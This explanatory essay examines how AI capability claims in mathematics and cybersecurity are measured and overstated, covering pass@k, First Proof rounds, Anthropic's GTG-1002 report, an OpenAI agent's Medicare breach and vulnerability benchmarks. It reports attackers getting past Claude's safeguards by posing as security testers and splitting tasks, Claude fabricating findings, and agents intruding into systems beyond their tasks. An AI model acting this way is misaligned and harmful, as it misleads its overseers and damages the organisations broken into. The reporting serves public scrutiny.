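On FrontierMath Erdős, GPT-6 Astra scored 2 out of 68 from single attempts, or 5 counting the extra attempts. A press officer could truthfully quote either score. They could also mention only Problem 1, which Astra disproved in a run costing $405, and omit the total cost of all the attempts, which Adamczewski and Bloom put at over $220,000.

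A run picked because it worked gives little idea of how often the system succeeds. This is why Tao objects to announcements that omit the failures.

### How repeated attempts raise the success rate

Suppose a model has probability p of solving a problem on each attempt, and that one attempt doesn't affect the next. It fails an attempt with probability 1 − p, so it fails k attempts in a row with probability (1 − p)ᵏ. Researchers call the chance of at least one success pass@k:

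pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

A model that succeeds on 5% of independent attempts has about a 40% chance of at least one success in 10 attempts and about a 92% chance in 50. A company that films 50 attempts will very probably have a success to show, even though a customer who tries once will probably see a failure.

The 92% is a fair figure when a quick automatic check can pick out a correct answer. If the answers are Lean proofs, the proof checker rejects the invalid ones and the user sees only a correct proof, though this takes up to 50 times as much computation as a single attempt. Without such a check, the user gets 50 answers, of which two or three are right on average, and has to work out which. Someone who picks one at random is right only 5% of the time. An expert who reads them all can do much better, but then the 92% measures what the model and the expert achieve together.

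AI can do some of the checking, though less reliably than Lean. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026), which presents a harness called Ansatz, includes an experiment in which AI workers reviewed 831 of their own mathematical results and rejected 3. A separate AI verifier then checked 206 of the accepted results and rejected 20.

Putting an average success rate into the formula is also a mistake, because Astra evidently has an excellent chance on a few problems and little or none on most. If it had a 3% chance on every Erdős problem, 50 attempts at each would solve about 53 of the 68. In fact, Astra solved Problem 74 in all six attempts and Problem 126 in all four, but failed in all 172 attempts at 56 of the unsolved problems. Repetition helped mainly on two problems between these extremes, 548 and 571, each of which Astra solved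 in one of three attempts.

### Two edited demonstrations

Companies can also mislead people by editing a demonstration. In December 2023 Google released a video in which someone draws, moves objects around and chats, while its new model Gemini seems to watch and reply aloud. That conversation never happened. Google had given the model still frames from the footage and typed prompts, some of them more helpful than the words in the video. In one scene Gemini appears to recognise rock, paper, scissors from silent hand gestures, but Google's own blog post showed that the model had received pictures of all three gestures together, with a hint that they were from a game. Google disclosed in the video's description that it had reduced the delays and shortened the answers, but viewers could not have guessed the rest from that. The video misrepresented the 2023 model, though it was a reasonable preview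 of Google's current assistant, which can talk with people about live video from their phones.

In March 2024 the startup Cognition introduced Devin as "the first AI software engineer", with a video of it doing a paid job from the freelance site Upwork. Carl Brown, a programmer who runs the YouTube channel Internet of Bugs, compared the video with the job description and the public code. The client had wanted instructions for running an existing image-recognition model on a rented server. Devin ran the model but did not deliver the instructions. Cognition's narrator did not mention this, or that some of the bugs Devin fixed were in files it had written itself, or that the work stretched over hours. Brown got the same model running in about half an hour.

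Brown's criticism of Devin was right in 2024, but it would be a poor guide to current coding agents, such as those that wrote the Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem.

### First Proof's trial round

In February 2026, Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues shared ten questions from their own research for the first round of First Proof (*First Proof*, 2026). They had not yet published the answers, which the organisers released after a week. Anyone could enter with any system. Together the AI systems solved at least six of the ten, according to the Harvard Mathematics Department's *First Proof’s second batch of math problems test AI*. But the organisers did not formally grade the entries, and some were nearly impossible to check.

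They also couldn't verify that the AI had worked alone. The rules forbade mathematical help from people, but Silicon Reckoner's *The Future of Math Research in the Age of AI* quotes OpenAI's admission that it ran its model with "limited human supervision". Staff sometimes suggested that the model retry strategies that had looked fruitful in earlier attempts. This help matters because knowing which approach deserves another try is a large part of research. *Takeaways from the First-Proof Trenches*, by Armstrong, Kempe and Munos, reports AI solutions to two of the problems, still under audit, and its first lesson is that one prompt isn't enough.

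### The second round

In the second round, the organisers ran every system themselves. *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) describes ten new problems, each with an unpublished human proof of at most eight pages. Each system received all ten at once and had 24 hours to answer, with no further contact. It had to rely on models the public could use, and its developers had to let First Proof publish the code and logs.

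About 30 specialists then graded the 39 solutions, with two or three referees for each. The organisers gave the systems animal names, such as Ocelot and Badger, so that the referees wouldn't know which system had written which solution. A solution passed if it was essentially flawless or needed only minor revisions. A mathematical gap counted as minor if the referee would trust a specialist to fix it without anyone reviewing the correction.

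| System | Problems passed | Total | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil, a harness from ETH Zurich and Aarhus University | 1, 2, 3, 5, 7, 9 | 6 | $3,186 |
| Moonshot, a harness from UCLA | 1, 2, 6, 7, 9 | 5 | $4,799 |
| ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, one prompt per problem | 1, 2, 6, 7, 9 | 5 | $117 |
| Momus, a harness from Princeton | 7 | 1 | $1,014 |
| At least one of the four | 1, 2, 3, 5, 6, 7, 9 | 7 | $9,116 |

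No single system solved seven problems. The total is a kind of pass@4, which counts a problem as solved if any of four attempts succeeds, and 30 specialists picked out the successes. To get seven, a mathematician would have to run ProofCouncil and one other system, then decide which answers to believe. Only 17 of the 39 solutions passed, and some of the failed ones were convincing. For Problem 5, about a randomly disturbed heat equation, ProofCouncil found a correct proof by a new route that impressed the referees. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro claimed a complete proof too, but it had treated a theorem that holds "almost everywhere" as if it held everywhere. Abouzaid and colleagues think a non-expert would have trouble isolating that error.

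ProofCouncil might have scored seven by itself, but errors in OpenAI's service prevented it from submitting anything for Problem 6. The organisers find it plausible that it would otherwise have passed that problem, so Scientific American's *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet* gives the best score as six or seven. Momus also had technical trouble and could probably have scored higher without it.

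Higher costs did not consistently bring higher scores. UCLA's harness used the same model as ChatGPT 5.5 Pro and passed the same five problems at 41 times the price. ProofCouncil's attempt at Problem 4, a geometry problem, cost $951 and failed to solve it, though the system made some progress and reported that it had not proved the result.

ChatGPT's answer to Problem 4 was much worse. It deduced the result in a few easy steps from a theorem it attributed to an earlier paper by Larry Guth, who had contributed the problem, but that paper contains no such theorem. The referees saw milder versions of this fault throughout. The systems tended to prove routine steps in great detail, then justify the hardest one only by citing "standard arguments" or a paper that did not contain it.

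They also left out citations they should have included. Problem 2 adapts a question about paper Möbius bands that Richard Schwartz had recently answered in a published article. Three systems solved it by translating Schwartz's proof, in places line by line and with the same labels B, T, D and H. Two of them never cited the article, and the third cited it only as background for something else. All three passed because the referees could not mark a correct proof down further for bad citations. A journal would probably have rejected at least one of them outright.

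Nature reported the round under the headline *Humans outperform AI at this highly rigorous mathematics test* (Castelvecchi, 2026). That comparison has a selection problem, because the organisers accepted only questions that people had already answered, which guaranteed a human score of ten out of ten. No mathematician had to answer ten questions from ten fields in a day. The two mathematicians who contributed Problem 6 had worked on it for four or five months, and ChatGPT solved it for $11.

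### The third round

First Proof (2026) announced the results of its third round on October 14. ProofCouncil answered nine of ten new problems correctly, and GPT-6 Astra by itself answered seven. The Ansatz paper relays the other scores from the official report: four for a harness called MerLean, three for Anthropic's Siege and none for Humanize. First Proof's *Third Batch* (2026) lists Humanize's base model as Kimi K3, an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. Referees found it generally less capable than GPT-5.2 Pro, the leading model of December 2025.

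Every problem was solved by at least one system, but here too no system solved them all. The round also introduced negative marks for wrong answers, to discourage submissions without a proof. Siege submitted nothing for five problems and got three of the other five right. A mathematician who has to check every answer might prefer Siege to a system with a slightly higher score and many more false proofs.

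ProofCouncil's bill fell to $1,888, and the bill for OpenAI's model fell from $117 to $36. Citations improved but were still often poor. Referees considered them adequate in four of Astra's ten solutions and seven of ProofCouncil's. First Proof says both systems improved by two problems since June, which credits ProofCouncil with seven in the June round. The two rounds are not exactly comparable, because the October problems were new, their human proofs could run to 12 pages and the scoring had changed. The next round is due in January 2027.

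### Public and internal models

First Proof tests only public models because its organisers want to inform mathematicians about tools they can use. Its scores can therefore understate what companies' private models can do. The rule excluded Google's Aletheia and the full version of Anthropic's Mythos from the June round. OpenAI had announced its counterexample to the unit distance conjecture eight days before testing began, but the model that found it was also internal. Barreto told Castelvecchi that he would have liked to see the companies' internal models tested, to learn where the frontier was.

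OpenAI's *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence* records that the company began training a new internal model on August 28 and that the model had resolved more than 100 long-standing open problems by September 21. A sceptic who cited the June scores in late September as the limit of AI's ability would have been badly out of date. But the company's figure doesn't measure how the model would do under First Proof's conditions.

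### A later score of ten out of ten

First Proof published the answers to its June problems, so other teams can now try the problems under their own rules. The Ansatz paper reports ten passes out of ten from a September run, in a chart that also shows ProofCouncil's six. According to the paper's supplementary notes, Ansatz solved eight problems within its time limit, and a ninth after the team lifted the limit and forced it to consult another copy of the model about strategy. The tenth pass was for a partial answer to Problem 3. First Proof's referees had also passed a partial answer to that problem.

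Eight is the best figure to compare with ProofCouncil's six, but even that comparison favours Ansatz, which used a newer model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The published answers had also been online for three months, although the team blocked web access during the run. The team graded its results against the published answers and referees' summaries, rather than sending the full proofs to new referees. It disclosed all of this, so outsiders can work out the lower figure.

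### Counting the failures

Many announcements report only successes. In August OpenAI published *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* (2026), which it described as "a selection of ten results". Ten important results are impressive however many attempts they took, but readers can't calculate a success rate from them alone.

OpenAI's much larger October release did come with a count of the problems attempted. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 open problems, and it counts 372 results where Torres counts 377. The success rate was therefore about 9%, or about 6% counting only the problems that OpenAI considers fully solved. The paper's very rough estimate is that each result took $100 to $1,000 of computing. If the failed runs cost about as much, the cost per result was about 11 times higher, or roughly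 $1,100 to $11,000, which is still very cheap for the solution to an open problem.

The release is less informative about human help. OpenAI says most of the results took a single prompt, but according to Leech and colleagues, it published the prompts for only ten, along with condensed summaries of the model's attempts. Readers therefore can't check whether the other prompts contained hints. Besides the three proofs it withdrew, OpenAI had repaired 14 others by October 10, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for mathematics at this level.

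Another remedy is to choose the problems at random before knowing which ones AI can solve. For *Beyond Selected Breakthroughs*, Jenne, Brown and colleagues (2026) collected conjectures from recent mathematics papers and drew a random sample of 200. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a proof or counterexample for 82 of them (41%). Two stronger models then worked in turn on the remaining conjectures, using the earlier attempts, and raised the total to 125 (63%). The median cost of each pass was under $2 per conjecture.

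The team does not claim to have solved most of a random sample of open conjectures, though a headline could describe the result that way. It used AI models to review the 125 answers, 84% of which passed, and did not ask experts to verify them. Some counterexamples were objects that the conjectures were probably meant to exclude, such as a graph with a single point. Random selection prevents people from choosing only the successes, but someone still has to check which answers are correct and address the intended question.

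### What an announcement should disclose

For an informal experiment after the June round, First Proof asked the public to submit complete transcripts and a record of the computing they had used. Companies could reasonably follow a similar standard when they announce a result:

- Attempts: how many problems the team tried, how many times it tried each one, which versions of the model it used, and how it picked out the successes.
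- Prompts: the full wording, including hints, supplied papers and suggestions to retry a particular approach.
- Cost: the money and computing time spent on all the attempts, as well as on the one that worked.
- Human edits: what people corrected, cut or rewrote, with the model's original output beside the published version.
- Failures: which problems remain unsolved, which wrong answers the model presented as correct, and which results the team later withdrew.

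A company can publish all of this without releasing the model. Some prompts may contain confidential material, but the number of problems tried is a single figure that the team that ran the experiment should already know.

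## Reports of cyberattacks carried out by AI

Outsiders can recheck a Lean proof, but no single party holds all the evidence of a cyberattack. The victim has the traces the attackers left. The attackers know how much of the work they did themselves. If they used a commercial AI model, the company that runs it has a record of their requests. Everyone else depends on what these parties choose to publish.

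### Evidence that outsiders can check

*An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks* (Murray, 2025) explains that investigators who report on a break-in usually publish indicators of compromise. These are technical traces, such as the fingerprints of malicious files or the addresses of computers the attackers controlled. Other organisations can search their own systems for these traces, and a match suggests that the same attackers targeted them too.

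Indicators can show that an attack was real without showing that AI was involved. In October 2025 the security firm Volexity published indicators for a group, probably linked to China, that it believed was using language models. Volexity based this conclusion on the pace and variety of the group's campaigns and on some nonsensical decisions. The Stack quotes the firm's warning that no single piece of evidence can prove such use. An AI company's logs are much more direct evidence of what its model did, but they also have gaps.

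| Evidence | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Indicators of compromise | Whether the same attackers targeted others | Whether they used AI |
| The victim's logs | What the attackers did, and when | Whether a person or a program chose each step |
| The AI company's logs | What people asked the model to do, and how it responded | Whether the attack worked |
| A named victim | Who can confirm or deny the break-in | How much of the work AI did |
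| A government or second firm | Whether anyone else saw the attack | Whether they had evidence of their own or relied on the first report |

Companies often have good reasons to withhold this evidence. Naming a victim can harm it, logs may contain stolen data or usable attack instructions, and attackers can use published indicators to work out what to change. A company may also want to avoid embarrassment. Fortune (2026) reports that a swarm of OpenAI's agents hijacked a German wiki, and that OpenAI confirmed this only after Reuters broke the story. Unnamed employees said executives had pressured them to keep quiet, while OpenAI denied that its lawyers had pressured anyone. Some real attacks by AI may therefore never become public.

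### Anthropic's report on GTG-1002

The best-known claim of an AI-run attack comes from Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025). In mid-September 2025, the company detected a group using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to try to spy on about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic named the group GTG-1002 and considered it Chinese state-sponsored. It confirmed "a handful" of successful break-ins. Over the next ten days, it banned the accounts, notified affected organisations and worked with the authorities.

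The attackers built a harness that split each attack into small tasks that looked harmless on their own, and gave these to several copies of Claude. To get past the model's safeguards, they claimed to work for security firms that were testing their clients' defences. They also chose the targets. Claude looked for weaknesses, tested them and sorted the stolen data by its intelligence value. The attackers had to approve any move from exploring a network to attacking it, the use of stolen passwords on other systems and the choice of which data to take.

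Anthropic says that during the attacks Claude frequently overstated its findings and sometimes made them up, reporting passwords that didn't work and presenting public information as a major discovery. The attackers had to check everything it told them, which Anthropic calls an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. This admission makes the report more credible because it weakens the company's own headline claim. But it also means that Claude's statements in the logs are poor evidence that a break-in succeeded. Anthropic says it confirmed the successful break-ins, but it doesn't name the victims or explain how it confirmed them.

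The news coverage got some of this wrong. CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work* is among the more careful articles, but its first sentence says the group used Claude to breach at least 30 organisations, when that was the number it targeted.

### What "80 to 90 percent" measures

According to the full report, AI carried out 80 to 90 percent of the "tactical" work, meaning the individual steps of the attacks. Anthropic's shorter announcement claims more broadly that AI performed 80 to 90 percent "of the campaign", with perhaps four to six critical human decisions per campaign.

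Anthropic inferred the figure from the number, speed and pattern of the requests. At the peak there were thousands, often several per second, which is far too fast for a person to type. Claude also took in much more data than it wrote, which suggests it was analysing stolen files rather than explaining things to someone. This is good evidence of automation, but it isn't enough to establish a particular percentage, and Anthropic does not show its calculation.

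How much of the work Claude did depends heavily on what one counts. In one example from the report, Claude worked for one to four hours and a person for two to ten minutes, so Claude did between 86% and 99% of the work measured by time. The person's share was much larger if one counts important decisions, since the attack went ahead only with their approval. Neither measure includes building the harness, which Jacob Klein, the head of Anthropic's threat intelligence team, described to CyberScoop as the hardest part and "human intensive".

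Klein also estimated, more usefully, that the same work would otherwise have taken a team of about ten people. If one person with the harness could do that work, the harness saved about 90% of the labour. Klein described the operation as "not fully automatic or fully agentic", which is fairer than the report's claim of an attack "largely executed without human intervention".

### Objections and replies

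Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher, complained that the report contained no indicators of compromise and that defenders could already detect the techniques it described. Murray points out that without indicators, other organisations couldn't tell whether the same group had attacked them. Klein replied that Anthropic had shared indicators privately with technology firms, research labs and others that have information-sharing agreements with it. That may have protected those organisations, but it didn't help anyone else check the report.

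Beaumont is right that the tools were ordinary. Lawfare answers that this is what one would expect, and Anthropic wrote that the attackers' custom work went into connecting existing tools. Anthropic claimed that Claude ran familiar attacks on many targets at once with little supervision. The use of ordinary tools is weak evidence against that claim, though it would be decisive against a claim that Claude invented new kinds of attack.

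Ars Technica's *Researchers question Anthropic claim that AI-assisted attack was 90% autonomous* (2025) asks how useful the automation was if so few attacks succeeded, and whether people using traditional methods would have done better. Nobody knows, because the two approaches weren't compared. A handful of successes out of 30 attacks could still be worthwhile for a tenth of the labour.

The 90% figure is Claude's share of the work, not its success rate. Dan Tentler, the founder of the security company Phobos Group, misreads it in the same article when he asks why models give attackers what they want "90% of the time" while other users get flattery, refusals and hallucinations. Anthropic says the attackers got plenty of hallucinations too.

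Jen Easterly, a former director of the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), credited Anthropic for disclosing the attacks but noted that it left out prompts, code samples, failures and how often people had to step in. Those details would have let specialists judge the 80 to 90 percent figure independently.

Outsiders can't check the link to China either. Klein cites the attackers' similarities to earlier Chinese state groups, their choice of targets, and their working hours of nine to six, with weekends off and an apparent break for a Chinese holiday. He told CyberScoop he had more evidence that he could not reveal. Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, found it strange that Chinese spies would use an American model whose maker was likely to catch them, and wondered whether they had wanted publicity.

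### Later evidence

MITRE, a US non-profit organisation that maintains a widely used catalogue of attack methods, has since added an entry on the campaign. Anthropic's account is the only source cited for the methods in the entry, so the entry is not independent confirmation. MITRE describes the attackers' connection to China only as "likely".

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) covers attacks from December 2025 to August 2026. Its overview of cyber operations mentions the earlier campaign only briefly, to say that all the types of attacker the company investigated now work in a similar way. It also describes the campaign's state sponsorship as "suspected", whereas in November 2025 Anthropic had expressed high confidence in it.

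However, Anthropic did publish indicators for several newer groups. *Anthropic caught Russia-linked spies using Claude in hacking operations* (Martin, 2026) reports that security experts largely applauded, although Anthropic gave no overall figures for misuse. A separate Anthropic analysis covers 832 accounts banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026, which may not be all the accounts it banned for that reason in that period.

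Microsoft's reporting supports one of the new cases. Anthropic describes a Russia-linked group that targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe, partly by tampering with hotel Wi-Fi. Microsoft had reported on the same hotel attacks in July and linked them to Midnight Blizzard, a group that Western intelligence agencies attribute to Russia's foreign intelligence service. There is little doubt that the hotel attacks took place, but the details of Claude's role still come from Anthropic.

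Unit 42, the research arm of the security company Palo Alto Networks, found a Chinese-speaking hacker who ran an agent on a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The agent searched for targets and started attacks without human help, but the hacker manually carried out the attacks that had a confirmed effect. These cases make Anthropic's account of GTG-1002 more plausible, since other attackers now use similar methods, but they provide no evidence for the figure of 80 to 90 percent.

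David Agranovich, who founded Meta's threat-disruption team and now works at Google, warned that companies will stop publishing such reports if nobody encourages or requires them to. The public knows about these cases only because Anthropic investigated its own customers. Critics who want more detail could get less if disclosure mainly brings companies bad press.

### The withdrawn ransomware paper

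Ransomware is malicious software that typically locks a victim's files until the victim pays. *Rethinking the Cybersecurity Arms Race* (Siegel, Zeijlemaker and colleagues, April 2025) linked 2,272 of 2,811 ransomware attacks, or 80.83%, to groups that used AI. Two of its four authors were from the MIT Sloan School of Management and two were from Safe Security, which sells cybersecurity products.

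The paper's body attributes the attacks to "threat actors utilizing AI", but its subtitle, "When 80% of Ransomware Attacks are AI-Driven", makes a stronger claim. In September, trade journalist Sivesind (2025) reported in *When Ransomware Meets AI* that AI had "powered" 80.83% of the attacks.

The paper's main fault is that Siegel and colleagues counted every attack by the groups they listed as AI users, whether or not AI played any part in it. Any reader could have found this by adding up the totals for the eight groups, which range from 815 attacks for LockBit to 74 for Funksec and sum to exactly 2,272. If AI had helped with one in ten of these attacks, it would have been involved in about 8% of all the attacks.

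The paper's claims about which groups used AI were also doubtful. TechRadar's *Well, that is awkward* (2025) quotes Beaumont, who monitors many of these groups, as saying that the paper had no evidence for describing almost every major group as using AI, and that the description was untrue. For four of the eight groups, the paper's footnotes cite only general CISA overviews. The paper also gives WannaCry and NotPetya as examples of AI-powered attacks, although both were conventional malware from 2017.

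After the criticism, MIT Sloan took the paper down and said it was being updated. Michael Siegel replied that the paper's main points were that the use of AI in ransomware was increasing and that a way to measure it was needed. Both points are reasonable, but the need for a way to measure AI use is hard to reconcile with a figure given to two decimal places. Techzine also reported that two MIT professors sat on the board of Safe Security, which was funding the collaboration. That connection was a good reason to read the paper closely, and examining its method exposed the problem.

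### PromptLock

On August 27, 2025, the Slovak security company ESET (2025) announced that it had discovered "the first AI-powered ransomware", which it named PromptLock. PromptLock contained prompts that a language model turned into code while the program was running, whereas ordinary malware arrives with its code already written. ESET had found it on VirusTotal, a website where people upload suspicious files for checking.

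In its technical post, ESET published fingerprints of seven files so that other researchers could look for the same software. ESET also said that it had not seen PromptLock in any real attack, and that the software was probably a proof of concept or unfinished work.

PromptLock's creators turned out to be researchers at New York University. CyberScoop's *NYU team behind AI-powered malware dubbed ‘PromptLock’* reports that they had uploaded their prototype to VirusTotal during final testing, and that ESET found it without knowing where it came from. ESET learned that it was NYU's work two days after announcing the discovery, according to NYU Tandon's *AI-Powered Ransomware That Sparked Concern Was NYU's Work*. ESET's own update is dated September 3. *Ransomware 3.0* (Raz, Udeshi and colleagues, 2025) describes the prototype as research software that can plan and carry out a complete ransomware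 attack without human involvement.

Tracing the files to their source settled the matter. Fingerprints alone would not have been enough, because they identify a file without showing who made it or why. By publishing a detailed description, ESET probably helped the NYU team recognise its own work, which made the mistake easier to correct.

ESET still maintains that PromptLock is the first known AI-powered ransomware. That claim is defensible because the program did use AI in the way ESET described, but the idea that criminals had made it turned out to be wrong. ESET had warned against that conclusion in its text but encouraged it in its headline. Md Raz, the paper's lead author, told CyberScoop that the coverage had spread so widely because the software "was presented as in the wild", meaning in use by real attackers.

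NYU Tandon's *Google Uncovers Malware Using LLMs to Operate and Evade Detection* reports that Google's analysts later found attackers using AI-powered malware outside the laboratory.

### The Medicare breach

In 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government website that publishes statistics on Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. Both OpenAI and the government acknowledged the break-in. Officials said the agent had been working on a health research task, according to Health Tech World's *OpenAI agent hacks government health portal* (2026). *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reports that the agent accessed both public and non-public files.

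Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI agent, Medicare portal, and a late email* (2026) pieces together the timeline from OpenAI's account and press reports:

- June 18: The agent gets into the portal. It reached four government systems in all.
- Mid-August: OpenAI discovers the breach while reviewing earlier training and testing.
- September 10: OpenAI sends a five-paragraph email to a public inbox at Services Australia, the agency responsible, 84 days after the breach.
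- September 15: Services Australia informs the Australian Signals Directorate, the government's cybersecurity agency.
- September 22: Services Australia first contacts OpenAI for details.

The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, made the breach public about two days later. *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”* (Hollingworth, 2026) reports that Albanese described it in a speech to the United Nations and complained to Sam Altman about the late disclosure.

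Outsiders have much of the evidence here that they lacked for GTG-1002. The victim and exact date are known, and OpenAI's email identified an affected page and file, which Services Australia could compare with its own records. Ministers released the email, and Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) describes other messages that show who knew what, and when. OpenAI also had little to gain from inventing a story in which its own agent broke into a government system and the company took months to tell anyone.

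OpenAI had been reviewing its earlier work because in July its models had got into Hugging Face, a platform where AI researchers share models and data. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) issued a public notice about that intrusion on July 24, before the Medicare breach was discovered.

The confirmation is not fully independent, because the government learned of the breach from OpenAI. Outsiders also depend on the company for most of what they know about the agent's behaviour. The agent apparently broke in without anyone telling it to, but outsiders would need the full instructions and logs to judge how far the task or the testing set-up led it to do so.

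Headlines such as SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026) are accurate, but many readers will have pictured an AI going through patients' medical histories. Albanese said no personal information was believed to have been accessed "at this stage". EconoTimes' *OpenAI Notified Services Australia Months After Medicare Portal Access* (2026) reports that by October, OpenAI's review had found no evidence that the model reached individual patient or client records.

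## Tests of how well AI can hack

After a real attack, outsiders often can't tell how much of the work the AI did. Testers can judge the AI's share much better because they choose the target, set the rules and keep the logs. But every test leaves out part of what a real attacker has to do.

| Test | What the AI does | What the test leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Puzzle contest ("capture the flag") | Finds a hidden piece of text in a deliberately weakened system | Joining dozens of steps across many machines |
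| Known vulnerabilities | Attacks a flaw that someone has already described | Finding the flaw, and often devising the attack |
| New vulnerabilities | Searches real software for unreported flaws | Whether an attacker could use them |
| Cyber range | Attacks a simulated network | Defenders who fight back, and usually the first break-in |

Testers also count successes differently. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) compiles about fifteen hacking benchmarks. On puzzle contests, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reports how often a model succeeds in a single attempt, while OpenAI reports pass@12, the chance that at least one of 12 attempts succeeds, which usually gives the same model a higher score.

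### GPT-4 and 15 known flaws

In an early experiment, the results depended heavily on what testers gave the model. Fang and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Agents can Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities*, collected 15 flaws that were already public but that some users had not yet fixed. Given the public description of each flaw, an agent built on GPT-4 exploited 13 of them (87%). Without the descriptions, it exploited one (7%). The team also tried GPT-3.5, eight open models and open-source vulnerability scanners, none of which exploited any of the flaws.

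So the agent could usually attack a flaw once someone had told it what was wrong, but it could rarely find one. Fang and colleagues made this clear, but *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) cites the 87% in a passage that mentions neither the 7% nor the number of flaws. The test had only 15 flaws, so one more failure would have lowered the score by almost seven points.

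Critics also complained that the team withheld its prompts, so nobody could repeat the experiment exactly. They pointed out too that working attack code for many of the flaws was already public, so the agent may have found or remembered someone else's attack. That possibility seriously weakens the claim that GPT-4 could devise attacks by itself. It matters less to someone who runs unpatched software, since a criminal can do just as much damage with a copied attack.

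Newer models have the same advantage on known flaws. When Anthropic asked Claude Mythos Preview to attack a set of known Linux flaws, the model referred in a few cases to published instructions for attacking them. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test built from known browser flaws, but 39% on a version rebuilt from flaws of the previous three months. Memory of the older flaws could explain part of the gap, but the new flaws may also be harder, since those in the original test were chosen as ones that attackers could probably use to run their own code.

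GPT-6 Astra scored 42.4% on ExploitGym, a test with 898 known flaws. Its makers estimate that only 60% to 70% of those flaws allow the required attack, so the model succeeded on roughly two-thirds of the flaws where success was possible.

### How a count of vulnerabilities shrinks

Testers can avoid the memory problem by having a model search for flaws that nobody has reported. The result is usually a count of flaws, which tends to shrink when people check them. Several agents may have reported the same flaw. Some flaws are too minor to matter, and others appear only in circumstances that an attacker couldn't create. The software's maintainers may also decide that a reported flaw is intended behavior.

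The maintainers of curl, a free program for transferring data that runs in phones, cars and televisions, have published unusually detailed accounts of bug reports produced by AI. *curl on OSS-Scanner* describes an AI scan that produced 45 reports. The maintainers accepted five as vulnerabilities, and lowered the severity of one of them from the scan's rating of medium to low. They considered 36 others "just bugs" and three not bugs at all. The last report was completely wrong, and its suggested fix would have created the vulnerability it warned about.

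The maintainers counted five of the 45 reports as vulnerabilities, though a press release could have announced all 45. Most of the other reports pointed to real bugs, and the count of five depends partly on what the maintainers consider a vulnerability. They now dismiss far-fetched dangers more readily than they used to.

For a long time, people sent curl worthless AI-written reports, and the project eventually stopped paying rewards for reported flaws. In *curl up 2026 summary*, curl's founder, Daniel Stenberg, dates the turning point to about March 2026. By late May, curl was receiving more than one report a day, double the 2025 rate, and their quality was "way higher than ever before". Halfway through the release cycle, the project already had a record 12 confirmed vulnerabilities waiting for its next release.

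Curl is therefore no longer a good example of AI bug reports being junk. Good reports create more work for maintainers, who can throw away nonsense but have to verify a real flaw, fix it, work out when it first appeared and write a warning for users. Stenberg was spending almost all his days on this and thought he might soon have to cut his hours.

### What Anthropic claimed for Mythos Preview

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced that Mythos Preview had found "thousands of zero-day vulnerabilities", many of them critical, in software that included every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic gave the model only to selected companies and open-source projects, under a programme called Project Glasswing.

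Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) describe a simple method in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*. Each agent received a program and its source code on an isolated computer, with a short instruction to find a vulnerability. The team assigned agents to different files to reduce duplicates, and used another copy of Mythos Preview to filter out trivial findings. Contractors then checked the most serious findings before Anthropic reported them to the software's makers.

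Software makers had fully fixed fewer than 1% of the flaws by the time of the announcement, so Anthropic could describe very few of them. Carlini and colleagues admitted that this made some claims hard to verify. To partly address this, they published hashes, which are short codes computed from documents, for some of the undisclosed flaws. A hash doesn't reveal its document, but once Anthropic releases the document, anyone can confirm that the company had it in April. The team promised to release each document within 135 days of reporting the flaw. Until then the hashes are weak evidence because, as the team pointed out, the documents could be empty.

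The evidence that many flaws were critical came from 198 reports that contractors had reviewed. The contractors agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89% of them, and were within one level of it in 98%. The team calculated that over a thousand more flaws would be critical if the rest of the findings were similar. But Anthropic sent its most severe findings for review first, so the 198 were probably not a typical sample. A contractor's agreement with a rating is also weaker evidence than a maintainer's acceptance of a flaw, because Anthropic was paying the contractors.

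The few flaws that Anthropic did describe were real, though not all were dangerous. One had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, and would have let an attacker crash machines remotely. Mythos Preview found it in one of a thousand runs, which together cost under $20,000 and produced several dozen other findings. The successful run cost under $50, but Carlini and colleagues warn that this figure makes sense only in hindsight. Another flaw had survived for 16 years in FFmpeg, a heavily tested video-processing program. Carlini and colleagues did not consider it critical and thought it would be hard to turn into a working attack.

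Anthropic's most striking comparison was of how often two models turned a set of Firefox flaws into exploits, meaning working attacks. The older Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded twice in several hundred attempts, and Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times. According to a footnote, the target was a test version without the browser's sandbox, the barrier that normally contains such an attack. Mozilla had already fixed the flaws in the next version of Firefox. The result is good evidence that Mythos Preview was far better at writing exploits than its predecessor, which attacked the same flaws, but it doesn't show that Mythos Preview found 181 ways to take over an ordinary user's computer.

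### What outsiders found

Stenberg signed up for access to Mythos Preview but never received it. Somebody else scanned curl with the model and sent him the report, which listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. After several hours, his team judged that only one was a vulnerability, and that its severity was low. Three were false alarms about behaviour that curl's documentation describes, and the fifth was an ordinary bug. Stenberg concluded that the hype around the model "was primarily marketing".

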